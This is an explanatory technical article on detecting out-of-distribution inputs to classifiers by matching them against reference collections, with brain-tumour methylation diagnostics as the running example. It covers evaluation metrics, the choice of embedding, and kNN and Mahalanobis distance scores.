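# Detecting inputs outside a classifier's training distribution by matching them to reference data

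## Why a classifier needs a separate check on its inputs

In machine learning, out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs unlike the data a model learned from. It matters most for classifiers, programs that assign each input one label from a fixed list, such as a tumour type, a spoken word or the subject of a photograph. A classifier learns to assign these labels from examples, and its measured accuracy holds for inputs of the same kind as those examples. In use, it also receives other kinds of input and labels them too, often with a high confidence score.

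One safeguard, unsupervised reference matching, checks inputs without changing the classifier. A laboratory or company keeps a reference collection of examples it trusts and looks up the ones most similar to each new input. It flags the input if even the closest examples are very different from it, or if they are known bad samples. The comparison uses the input's features and ignores the classifier's verdict. Any labels on the stored examples only help interpret the result.

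### A sarcoma among brain tumours

Cells carry chemical marks called methyl groups on their DNA, and the pattern of these marks differs between tissues and between the tumours that grow from them. An array, a chip with probes for several hundred thousand sites on the genome, can measure this pattern in a biopsy. University Hospital Heidelberg began using a classifier of these patterns in its routine diagnosis of brain tumours in 2015. *Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics* (Capper, Stichel and colleagues, 2018) describes how the classifier works. The version in the paper has 91 classes, 82 for tumours and 9 for non-tumour tissue. For every sample it returns 91 scores, which always add up to 1.

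Most sarcomas, which are cancers of bone or soft tissue, have no entry among the 91 classes, and there is no entry for "none of the above". The scores still add up to 1, so if someone submits one of these sarcomas, some brain class will get the highest score. The pathologists accept a class only if it scores 0.9 or more, but this helps only when the sarcoma's score is spread over many classes. A sarcoma that looks somewhat like one brain class and hardly at all like the other 90 can still pass.

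In *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 2,204 samples from a public dataset with 91 brain classes. They then tested it on a sarcoma dataset, after removing 170 samples of types that both datasets contain, such as schwannoma and chordoma, because those types were not foreign to the network. Its confidence on the remaining 907 samples ranged so widely that they could not be identified as foreign by confidence alone. The problem also occurs in clinical practice, where a deployed classifier gave 14 of 33 samples from outside its training data a score above 0.9.

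The reason lies in the softmax, the function that turns a neural network's raw class scores into probabilities. The network first computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. With z₁ to z₉₁ for the logits, the probability of class k is

exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₉₁)).

A sample with a logit of 10 for one class and 2 for each of the other 90 has a top softmax probability of exp(8) / (exp(8) + 90), or about 0.97. A sample with a logit of 1 for the top class and −7 for the rest also gets 0.97, because only the gap of 8 matters, and the exponential function turns that gap into a factor of nearly 3,000. Softmax confidence therefore measures how strongly the network prefers one known class to the others. It ignores the overall level of the logits, which might have shown that the sample fits none of the classes well.

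Even so, the field began with a method that relies on the softmax. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed treating a low top softmax probability as a warning. They knew that this probability is misleading by itself, because a network trained to read handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But a randomly chosen digit had a higher top probability than a randomly chosen noise image in 90% of cases, so a high enough cut-off separates most of the digits from most of the noise.

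The baseline was worse at detecting inputs from outside the training distribution when they resembled the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a network trained to tag parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal* on words from tweets and weblogs. The baseline's detection score, which had been 90% for digits and noise, was 80% for the tweets and only 61% for the weblogs, whose style is closer to newspaper prose (50% is chance). The network's average confidence on the weblogs was 93%.

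Low confidence also has causes other than unfamiliarity. Capper and colleagues give the example of a glioblastoma, a common and aggressive brain tumour, that scores 0.6 for one subclass, 0.2 for another and 0.13 across four more. No single class comes near 0.9, yet the sample is plainly a glioblastoma. The Heidelberg remedy is to add up the scores within a family of related classes, which gives 0.93. Image classifiers with many similar classes have the same problem. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* proposes the largest logit as a better baseline for them, and this does differ between the two imaginary samples above (10 against 1).

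The experiments in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) support this on two large image collections, ImageNet and Places365. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared about twenty scores. Those based on class probabilities were best at catching ordinary mistakes on familiar images. Under stronger shifts, scores based on the geometry of the network's internal features did better in convolutional networks, an older design for image recognition, but results were more mixed for a newer transformer. This is a fair argument for running both checks, using confidence for close calls between known classes and distance for inputs from outside them.

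A better classifier would help to some extent. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) summarises work in which classifiers that were more accurate on known classes were also better at detecting unknown ones, across many network designs. But even a more accurate classifier would have no correct class for the sarcoma among its 91.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

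An input is in-distribution if it comes from the kind of data that the classifier learned to handle, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write the training data as a joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y. Semantic shift is a change in P(Y), and therefore also in P(X), that occurs when an input belongs to a new class, as the sarcoma does. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while the classes stay the same, such as when a glioblastoma is measured on a newer model of array. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes and gives the example of a camera system. A bicycle is a semantic shift if the system never learned bicycles. Nightfall is a covariate shift because the objects are still familiar, though the system may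 perform worse.

Real inputs often differ from the training data in both ways. In the experiment by Alom and colleagues, the sarcoma data came from a newer array model than the brain data, so the equipment could account for part of the difference between them. The reverse experiment, in which a network was trained on the sarcomas and then given the brain samples, offers some reassurance. In that experiment, 72 brain-dataset samples of the types shared by both datasets were still identified as familiar, even though they came from the older array.

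Whether a detector should flag covariate shift depends on the application. Most research targets semantic shift, because developers want a classifier to handle new lighting or a new camera rather than have a detector reject those inputs. Yang and colleagues make an exception for high-risk applications such as medical imaging, where it may be better for a model to reject any input that differs from its training data. They define OOD inputs as those to which the model cannot or should not generalize, which covers both cases.

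Near-OOD inputs are hard to tell from in-distribution data and far-OOD inputs are easy. The weblogs were near-OOD for the newspaper tagger, and the tweets were somewhat farther off. The distinction depends on the reference data as much as on the input. When Claros Olivares and Brockmeier sorted image collections into near, middle and far groups, photographs of house numbers landed in the middle group relative to one training set and in the far group relative to another. In tumour diagnosis, near-OOD inputs are the common concern. *Advancing CNS tumor diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification* (Sill, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer Heidelberg classifier with 184 subclasses, up from 91 classes. A tumour type that only the newer version recognises was OOD for the older one, and probably near-OOD, since it is still a brain tumour.

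Several related tasks share much of their vocabulary. Anomaly detection looks for any departure from a predefined normal state, such as a defect on an assembly line, and treats everything normal as one group. Novelty detection looks for members of new classes, usually for further study or training, and does not need to sort familiar inputs into classes. Open-set recognition requires a classifier to sort familiar inputs into their classes and reject inputs from unknown ones. OOD detection is very similar to open-set recognition, but Yang and colleagues describe it as covering more tasks and allowing a wider range of methods, such as training on extra data from outside the known classes. Papers also define these terms differently. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) pairs OOD detection with semantic shift and anomaly detection with covariate shift, whereas Yang and colleagues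 use anomaly detection for both kinds of shift.

### Scoring inputs and grading the scores

Comparing two raw array readings site by site is a poor way to judge similarity, because many sites carry mostly noise. Detectors therefore usually work on an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an input, arranged so that similar inputs get nearby lists. Alom and colleagues condense 50,000 methylation measurements into 500 numbers taken from an inner layer of the network. A detector uses the embedding to compute an OOD score, a single number that rises as the input looks less like the reference collection. Distance to the closest references is one such score. The softmax baseline also gives an OOD score if its highest probability is negated.

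The usual grade for an OOD score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots correct detections against false alarms at every possible threshold, but the area has a simpler meaning. It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random in-distribution input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Take three brain tumours with scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, and three sarcomas with scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. They form nine pairs:

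| | Brain tumour, 0.2 | Brain tumour, 0.6 | Brain tumour, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcoma, 0.5 | sarcoma higher | sarcoma lower | sarcoma lower |
| Sarcoma, 0.8 | sarcoma higher | sarcoma higher | sarcoma higher |
| Sarcoma, 0.9 | sarcoma higher | sarcoma higher | sarcoma higher |

The sarcoma has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. (A tie would count as half a pair.) AUROC does not depend on how common OOD inputs are, so in a clinic that rarely sees them, a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms.

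A laboratory has to pick one threshold, and FPR95 measures performance at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs accepted at that threshold, so lower is better. With only three brain tumours, accepting 95% means accepting all three, which puts the threshold at 0.7. The sarcoma at 0.5 is then wrongly accepted, and FPR95 is 1/3.

FPR stands for "false positive rate", and papers differ on which group is positive. Yang and colleagues count in-distribution inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. If OOD inputs are positive, the FPR is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the example, catching all three sarcomas means flagging every input that scores 0.5 or higher, including two of the three brain tumours, so the FPR becomes 2/3. Hendrycks and Gimpel show that swapping the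 labels doesn't change the AUROC if the scores also change sign, so it stays at 7/9 in the example.

The difference matters for reading published results. Alom and colleagues define their rate only as false positives at 95% true positives, and they report 0.1340 for their recommended method on the brain-trained network. This is almost certainly the share of in-distribution brain samples flagged by mistake, because 0.1340 equals 80 of the 597 such samples in the test, and no whole number of the 907 sarcomas gives the same rate. A reader who took it for the share of sarcomas missed would misjudge the detector.

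### The check in five steps

For the brain-tumour classifier, reference matching runs as follows.

1. Collect references. The laboratory gathers samples whose identity it trusts, from every class that the classifier covers. It can add known failures, such as contaminated samples, so that a close match with one of them also counts as a warning.
2. Embed. The same procedure turns every reference, and later every new sample, into a list of numbers.
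3. Measure distance. For each new sample the program finds the nearest references and computes an OOD score. One of the scores that Alom and colleagues tested is the average straight-line distance to the five nearest.
4. Set a threshold. The laboratory scores a calibration set, meaning in-distribution samples that it kept out of both the training data and the reference collection, and decides how many of these it can afford to flag by mistake.
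5. Act on the flag. A sample beyond the threshold gets a quality flag, a warning attached to the classifier's output. Alom and colleagues suggest review by a specialist pathologist, further molecular tests or discussion by a tumour board.

None of these steps uses the classifier's prediction, but the check may still depend on the classifier. Alom and colleagues take their embedding from an inner layer of the classifier, and they list the quality of that network as one of their detector's limitations.

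The check tests whether an input is familiar, not whether the classifier's answer is right. Lu and Ishwaran (2025) point out in *General OOD Detection via Model-aware and Subspace-aware Variable Priority* that an input can look unusual only in features that don't affect the prediction, in which case the flag is a false alarm. The check can also miss errors. If a technician swaps the tubes of two patients with common brain tumours, both samples match the references closely and each patient gets the other's diagnosis. The Heidelberg laboratory looks for such mix-ups by comparing each patient's recorded sex with the sex that the array data indicate.

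## Building the reference collection and choosing the embedding

The stored references determine which inputs count as familiar, and the embedding determines which differences increase the distance between inputs. A mistake in either affects every score, and changing the threshold will not correct it.

### What goes into the collection

The simplest reference collection is the classifier's own training data. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) use it in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, measuring the distance from each new image to its k-th closest training image. A large distance means that the classifier was not trained on anything similar.

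A wider collection can also suggest what an unfamiliar sample is. Pathologists at University Hospital Basel run a matching service, EpiDiP, which held about 30,000 methylation profiles when *EpiDiP/NanoDiP* (Hench, Hultschig and colleagues, 2024) described it. The profiles come from public archives and the hospital's own cases, and cover cancers from across the body. Suppose a tumour in the cerebellum is a metastasis of small-cell lung cancer. A classifier trained only on brain tumours has no class for it, but in the wide collection its profile may land among lung cancers. A rule based only on distance would then not flag it, because it lies close to references. The program must therefore also check whether the nearest references belong to classes that the classifier covers.

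Each class needs enough references for the chosen k. The Basel group uses the 15 closest labelled references, and its collection holds at least 8 samples of each tumour type and usually more than 20. For a type with 8 references, at least 7 of the 15 neighbours must belong to other types. The distance to the 15th neighbour would then always be measured to another type, so this tumour would be flagged more often just because the collection holds few examples of it. Hench and colleagues advise caution with any type that has fewer than 15 references. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem because they had more training images per class than neighbours, using k = 50 with 5,000 images per class and k = 200 with 500.

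The references should also come from every site and instrument the classifier is meant to handle. In *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024) studied networks that outline the liver on medical scans. In their plot, the embeddings of 337 training scans from three public datasets clustered by dataset. A group of 26 scans from one dataset lay far from the average, and a physician judged their resolution low. A reference collection from a single hospital could therefore make another hospital's ordinary scans appear to be outside the training distribution.

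Adding references does not make the classifier more accurate. If a laboratory adds samples from a new scanner, before or after launch, without first testing the classifier on that scanner, inputs from it may no longer be flagged even though the classifier may still misclassify them. *Methylation profiling in neuropathological tumors diagnosis* describes a version of the Heidelberg classifier, MNP-Flex, that accepts data from different arrays and from DNA sequencing. A reference collection for such a classifier would need samples measured in each of these ways.

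The collection should also include known bad samples under their own label. The Basel group noticed that some profiles with very noisy signals formed tight clusters, and labelled them "DNADEG", for degraded DNA. If most of a new sample's 15 nearest references carry this label, the laboratory does not interpret the sample. The laboratory could not detect the problem from distance alone, because a degraded sample lies close to other degraded samples. Tumour cells grown in the laboratory also need a separate label, because their profiles cluster together and lie apart from those of the tumours they came from. A glioblastoma cell line is therefore a poor reference for a patient's glioblastoma.

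### Duplicates, wrong labels and mismatched preprocessing

If the collection holds five copies of one odd sample, an input near that sample can have all five as its nearest neighbours and look well supported. Duplicates shared between the collection and the calibration set do more harm, because a calibration sample with a copy in the collection has a distance of zero to its nearest neighbour. Enough of these make the threshold too strict, and the detector flags ordinary inputs.

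Several samples from one patient behave like near-duplicates. One of Woodland and colleagues' test sets contained 352 scans from only 71 patients. In another, six of the 27 scans came from a patient with a large liver tumour, and all six had noticeably higher distances than the rest. If those 27 scans were used as a calibration set, one unusual patient would account for more than a fifth of the data behind the threshold. A laboratory should therefore assign whole patients, rather than single scans, to the reference collection or the calibration set, and limit how many samples any patient contributes.

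Nearest-neighbour distance ignores labels, so wrong labels mainly affect the person who reads the neighbours' labels. They do more damage to the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from a class average relative to that class's spread. A few mislabelled samples shift the average and widen the spread, so an input from outside the training distribution can appear to belong to the class. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels*, Cohen, Abutbul and Hoshen (2021) chose nearest-neighbour distance for this reason, because their labels came from automatic clustering and contained errors.

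Correct labels can also become outdated. *DNA Methylation Profiling in IDH‐Mutant Gliomas* recommends that diagnostic reports state the classifier version, because a changed result may reflect new class definitions rather than a change in the tumour. Reference labels need a version number for the same reason.

Some correctly labelled references have extreme features. In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found training images whose features lay far from the average and closer to near-OOD images than to typical in-distribution ones. These references can make near-OOD inputs look in-distribution. The researchers set a limit for each feature and moved any reference value beyond it back to the limit. On one near-OOD set of photographs, this lowered the FPR95 of nearest-neighbour distance by 5.65%. In medicine, however, an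 extreme reference may be a genuine example of a rare subtype, and moving it would make the next patient with that subtype look out-of-distribution.

Differences in preprocessing can outweigh all of these problems. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise vehicles in simulated radar images. They added heavy random noise to the training images, which helped the networks cope with real radar images, and they used noisy images as references too. With a threshold set to allow about 1% false alarms, the detector flagged 1.3% to 1.6% of new noisy images. But when the researchers submitted simulated images without the noise, it flagged between 48% and 92% of them, depending on the network, because they had not been preprocessed like the references. The networks still classified these images accurately.

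The networks had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting weights, yet their results ranged from 48% to 92%. A laboratory that retrains its classifier must therefore embed all references again and set a new threshold, even if its accuracy has not changed.

Methylation laboratories face the same problem when they combine array models. EpiDiP keeps only the 400,962 sites that two models share and applies one normalisation procedure to all samples. *NUT midline carcinomas and their differentials by a single molecular profiling method*, a case report that used an earlier EpiDiP collection of some 15,500 profiles, reports that most references came from the older array. Where a sequencing method misses some of the shared sites, the Basel software fills in 0.49, close to the middle of the scale from 0 to 1. This does little harm when few sites are missing, but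 if many were, samples would move closer together because they shared invented values. Fast sequencing during an operation covers only 5,000 to 10,000 of the sites, so the software compares the sample with its references at those sites only.

### Four spaces for measuring distance

A laboratory can measure distance between raw features or between embeddings. The embeddings can come from an inner layer of the deployed classifier, from an encoder (a network that produces embeddings) that the laboratory trains separately, or from a general encoder trained by someone else. Each of these choices makes some kinds of novelty hard or impossible to detect.

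**Raw features** keep everything the instrument measured, including noise and differences between laboratories, so programs usually compare only a selection of them. EpiDiP ranks sites by how much they vary across samples and keeps the top 25,000, 50,000 or 75,000. This removes uninformative sites, but it can also remove the only sites where a new tumour type differs from the known ones. If the known types all have similar values at those sites, the sites vary little across the collection and EpiDiP drops them.

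An inner layer of the classifier is a convenient embedding because the classifier computes it anyway. The classifier also uses that layer's features to make its decision. In *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, Sjögren and Trygg (2021) give this as a reason to prefer an inner layer over a separate model, which may not capture the variation that makes the classifier fail.

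But the inner layer may lose the features that distinguish an unseen class. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance in the network's feature space separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks by features such as fur and legs, which dogs share, so it doesn't need to learn how a cat's face differs from a dog's.

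The mathematics of the last layer shows why training does not correct this. With h for the embedding, the network computes the logit of class k as

zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ,

where wₖ is a list of learned weights and bₖ a single learned number. Training adjusts the network according to its error on the known classes, and this error depends on h only through the logits. In the example there are three lists of weights, while h contains hundreds of numbers. Most directions in the embedding therefore have no effect on any logit. A difference between cats and dogs could survive in one of these directions by chance, but training does nothing to put it there. If a dog and a cat end up with the same embedding, no distance formula can separate them.

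A classifier with 91 tumour classes has to preserve many more distinctions than one with three, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and foreign images, an advantage that no real detector has. It still could not fully separate the harder foreign images from the familiar ones. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features. That is somewhat too strong, because nearest-neighbour distance can produce curved boundaries that a linear classifier cannot.

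Developers who can retrain the classifier may improve its embedding. Sun and colleagues compared ordinary training with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together in the embedding and pushes images of different classes apart. Averaged over five image collections, their nearest-neighbour detector wrongly accepted 29.15% of foreign images after ordinary training and 11.07% after contrastive training. Some of this gain may come from longer training, because the contrastive network made 500 passes through the data and the ordinary one made 100. On a harder test, with foreign images from classes similar to the known ones, the contrastive version still accepted 38.83%.

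**A separately trained self-supervised encoder** learns from examples without class labels. In the common contrastive form, the program makes two altered copies of each image, such as by cropping or recolouring it, and trains the encoder to place them close together and other images farther away. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses such an encoder, groups the in-distribution embeddings into clusters, and measures the Mahalanobis distance from each new image to the clusters. Because the encoder is trained to tell individual images apart, it is more likely to keep details that a cat-and-truck classifier would ignore.

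The encoder also learns to ignore whatever the alterations change. If training varies the colours at random, the encoder is unlikely to distinguish an input that differs from the training data only in colour. Inputs from classes similar to the training classes also remain difficult to detect. Cohen and colleagues list results for a contrastive method called CSI, trained without labels on ten classes of small photographs. It detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.998, but reached only 0.892 on photographs from related classes. Sjögren and Trygg's objection also applies, because this encoder is separate from the classifier. It can pass an input that the classifier gets wrong, or flag one that the classifier handles well.

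**A general pretrained encoder** is trained on very broad data. Two widely used image encoders are DINOv2, trained on images alone, and CLIP, trained on images with captions. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) leaves such a model unchanged and measures each input's Mahalanobis distance from a single average of all in-distribution embeddings, so the user needs neither class labels nor further training. This suits a laboratory with few examples of its own. The encoder keeps distinctions that were useful across its training data but may lack the fine distinctions of a specialised field.

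A pretrained embedding can match inputs on the wrong properties. Cohen and colleagues found that the nearest neighbours of out-of-distribution photographs in such an embedding came from many different classes, each similar to the photograph in some respect. After they adapted the encoder to clusters in their own data, the neighbours came mostly from one class and were less similar to the photograph, which made it easier to detect.

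Detection performance depends heavily on the encoder. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) tests the same detectors on a range of pretrained image models. Across twelve models fine-tuned on ImageNet, nearest-neighbour distance had an average FPR95 of 30.1% to 50.0%, depending on the model. Classification accuracy was a poor guide to detection performance, since models that differed by more than 10% in accuracy did not reliably differ in detection.

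No single out-of-distribution (OOD) score suits every encoder. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier trained a program on an older convolutional network to predict which scores would work best, then applied it to DINOv2 and CLIP. Its choice beat the best single score in only 3 of 12 comparisons. This was a hard standard because the best score was known only in hindsight, but the result still suggests testing each encoder and score together on data from the intended use.

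### Layer, length and number of dimensions

Most detectors use the network's penultimate layer, the last one before the logits. Earlier layers keep more detail about lighting, texture or scanner settings, so they can help detect changes in recording conditions, but they also raise more false alarms about harmless changes. Some Mahalanobis detectors combine several layers, but Sjögren and Trygg point out that the original version used known OOD examples to weight them. A laboratory without such examples has no comparable way to set the weights, so choosing one layer in advance is safer.

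The next choice is whether to normalise the length of the embeddings. Sun and colleagues divide each embedding by its length, so that (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8). Distance then depends only on the angle between two embeddings, which stops a few very long ones from dominating the comparison. They found this step important for nearest-neighbour distance. But it removes any information in the length, so two inputs look identical if they activate the same features, one weakly and one strongly. Janiak and colleagues therefore vary the amount of normalisation by dividing an embedding z by ‖z‖^β, where ‖z‖ is its length. Setting β = 0 changes nothing, while β = 1 gives every embedding the same length. The best value of β depended strongly on the model and the data.

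The number of dimensions matters because small random differences add up. Suppose measurements vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two samples is the sum of their squared differences, and each measurement adds 2 to it on average. If a new tumour type differs from the known ones by 3 units at ten measurements, that adds 90 to the squared distance.

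| Number of measurements | Average squared distance | Standard deviation | Effect of the new type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 400 | 40 | 90, or 2.25 standard deviations |
| 20,000 | 40,000 | 400 | 90, or 0.225 standard deviations |

With 200 measurements the new type stands out, but with 20,000 it is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The distances also become nearly equal relative to their size, with their squares varying by about 10% of the average for 200 measurements and 1% for 20,000. Real measurements are correlated, so the effective number of dimensions is usually much lower than the number of measurements, but the effect remains. Alom and colleagues, for instance, got better detection from 50,000 methylation sites than from all 408,000.

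Mahalanobis distance is also hard to use in many dimensions, because it requires estimating the training data's spread in every direction. Woodland and colleagues applied it to unreduced inner-layer features, on the order of 100,000 numbers per scan, with only 337 training scans. The average distance was about 1,200 for the training scans and more than a billion for the test scans, including those the network handled well. With so few scans, most directions showed no variation in the training data, so any new scan looked extreme. The AUROC was 0.48, no better than chance.

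Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces dimensions by keeping the directions in which the references vary most. With 256 such directions, the AUROC in the liver study rose to 0.93. Woodland and colleagues picked the number of directions that worked best on the same 27 test scans, so this figure is probably optimistic. On a set of computed tomography scans, PCA reached only 0.56. UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbours together in a low-dimensional map, did best there with 0.68. *Clinical Epigenomics in Rare Diseases* cautions that UMAP is sensitive to its settings, the choice of features and differences between batches, and it can also place an isolated sample inside an existing cluster.

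PCA can remove directions that are useful for detection, because OOD inputs may differ from the references in directions where the references vary little. For one of the models Janiak and colleagues studied, the best detection came mainly from the directions with the least variation, which PCA removes first. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed OOD examples to find those directions, and directions that helped on one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

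Sjögren and Trygg fit a low-dimensional flat surface to the training embeddings, with enough dimensions to account for a chosen share of the variance. Their OOD score is the distance from a new embedding to this surface, which is the size of the part discarded when the embedding is projected onto it. An embedding can lie on the surface but still be far from every reference, so they define a second distance, measured within the surface.

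### Storage, search and privacy

An embedding of 500 numbers takes about 2 kilobytes, so 30,000 references fit in 60 megabytes. Storing 50,000 methylation values for each would take 6 gigabytes. The laboratory computes the stored embeddings once, and each new input then needs one pass through the encoder and a search. At this scale a program can compare the input with every reference. Sun and colleagues note that approximate search can cover billions of images in milliseconds. Such a search sometimes misses the true nearest neighbour and returns a distance that is too large, so the laboratory should use the same search method for calibration as for new inputs.

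In the liver study, nearest-neighbour search on the unreduced features took about 0.02 seconds per MRI scan. Mahalanobis distance on the same features took about 2 seconds per scan. It also required 2.6 hours to invert a matrix beforehand and 75.5 gigabytes to store the inverse. After PCA, the differences in time and storage largely disappeared.

A reference collection made of patient records needs the same protection as the records themselves. Hench and colleagues designed their software to run on a small computer inside the hospital, so that patient data don't have to leave the building. Users upload files to their public server, however, and a snapshot from January 2024 included files uploaded since 2019. A hospital should check that its patients' consent covers such an upload. Storing embeddings instead of the original data reveals less, but an embedding can still be specific to one patient,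 and a match is often useful to a pathologist because it links back to the case. Sjögren and Trygg's method needs only the fitted surface and a threshold, so it can run without stored references, but then it can't show similar cases.

### Choosing an embedding

| Situation | Suitable embedding | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier is already in use, and the likely problems are inputs very different from its training data | An inner layer of the classifier, usually the penultimate one | It misses a new class that differs only in features the classifier ignores |
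| New classes may closely resemble known ones, and many unlabelled examples are available | A self-supervised encoder trained on those examples | It ignores whatever its training alterations changed, and may miss inputs that make the classifier fail |
| The inputs are ordinary photographs, and the laboratory has few examples of its own | A general pretrained encoder, tested on the intended data | Results vary widely between encoders, and matches may rest on irrelevant similarities |
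| The inputs are molecular measurements, and specialists want to inspect the matches | Selected raw features with identical preprocessing for references and inputs | Noise and laboratory differences hide small changes, and the selection may drop the informative sites |
| A missed novelty would be very costly, and staff can review more flags | The classifier's inner layer together with a separate encoder | Two detectors raise more false alarms than one, and they can still share a blind spot |

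## Measuring how far an input lies from the references

Once a laboratory has its references and an embedding, it needs a formula that turns an input's position relative to the references into one out-of-distribution (OOD) score. Some formulas measure the distance from the input to individual references. Others summarise each class by an average, a spread or a direction, and measure the distance to that summary. The formulas rest on different assumptions about how a class is laid out in the embedding, so they can rank the same two inputs in opposite orders.

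### Distance to nearby references

The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score of Sun and colleagues takes four steps.

1. Divide every reference embedding by its length and store the results z₁ to zₙ.
2. Divide the new input's embedding by its length to get z.
3. Compute the straight-line distance from z to every reference and sort the distances from smallest to largest.
4. Use the k-th distance as the OOD score.

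With z₍ₖ₎ for the k-th closest reference, the score is

rₖ(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

Suppose the references are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (5, 5), and the new input, or query, is (3, 3). The example leaves out the division by length, which would move (1, 1), (3, 3) and (5, 5) to the same point. The query is 2.83 from both (1, 1) and (5, 5), 3.61 from both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 4.24 from (0, 0). With k = 3, its score is the distance to the third-nearest reference, 3.61. An input at (0.5, 0.5), in the middle of the four clustered references, would score 0.71.

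Suppose someone mistakenly adds a bad sample at (3, 3.1) to the good references. The query's nearest distance falls from 2.83 to 0.1, so a detector with k = 1 would accept the query. The third-nearest distance falls only to 2.83, which is still four times the score of the familiar input. Three wrong references would have to lie close to the query to bring that score near zero.

Some detectors instead use the mean distance to the k nearest references. In the example, the wrong reference lowers this mean from 3.09 to 1.92, a larger relative drop than in the third-nearest distance. Sun and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well on four image collections, so the choice between them matters mainly when a collection contains errors.

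A larger k gives more protection against wrong references, but it can also make familiar inputs look foreign. With the original five references and k = 5, the query at (3, 3) scores 4.24 and the familiar input at (0.5, 0.5) scores 6.36. The familiar input's cluster has only four references, so its fifth neighbour is the distant one at (5, 5). Small tumour types in the Basel collection would have the same problem with k = 15.

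The best k also depends on the size of the collection. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues used k = 1,000 with about 1,000 images per class. When they kept a random 1% of the images and reduced k to 10, the share of foreign images that the detector accepted (FPR95) rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%. A laboratory that doubles its collection should therefore reconsider k.

Within a reasonable range, k often has little effect. Rainey and colleagues tried 1, 10 and 100 on their radar images and did not consider the differences significant. In one exception, on real images taken from a steeper angle than the training data, a network's detector flagged 89% with k = 1 and 72% with k = 100, a difference of about 19 images in a test of only 114.

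The kNN score makes no assumption about the shape of a class. If references form a long band or a ring, an input on the band or ring has close neighbours and gets a low score. The score does depend on density, meaning how closely packed the references are. For unit-length embeddings with m numbers each, the estimated density at z is

p(z) = k / (c · n · rₖ(z)ᵐ⁻¹),

where n is the number of references and c is a constant. A distance threshold is therefore also a density threshold, and it's the same for every class. Sun and colleagues prove that this rule matches the best possible detector for the estimated densities, provided that OOD inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere the references are sparse. A new tumour type that resembles a known one breaks this condition, because its samples concentrate near existing references.

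### Distance in units of a class's spread

The Mahalanobis distance replaces the individual references with an average for each class and a measure of spread. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the class-wise version that most later work builds on. The program first computes the average embedding μ꜀ of each class c. It then subtracts from every reference the average of its own class and computes one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences. This matrix records how much each feature varies within classes and how features vary together. The squared distance from class c is

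M꜀(z) = (z − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ꜀),

and the OOD score is the smallest M꜀(z) over all classes.

Suppose a class has its average at (0, 0), with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 in its two features and no correlation between them. The point (4, 0) is two standard deviations from the average, so its Mahalanobis distance is 2. The point (0, 2) is four standard deviations away, so its Mahalanobis distance is 4. In ordinary distance, (4, 0) is twice as far from the average as (0, 2). Lee and colleagues leave out the square root and would give these points 4 and 16, which doesn't change their order.

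This helps if the class really varies a lot in its first feature, but it also gives low scores to samples that a fault has shifted in that direction.

The spread in the example belongs to a single class. Lee and colleagues instead pool the spread over all classes, which can reverse the result. Suppose a second, equally large class lies far away and has variances of 0.25 and 4. The pooled variance is then 2.125 in both directions. The point (4, 0) now scores 2.74 and the point (0, 2) scores 1.37, so (4, 0), an ordinary member of the first class, appears more foreign than (0, 2), a real outlier.

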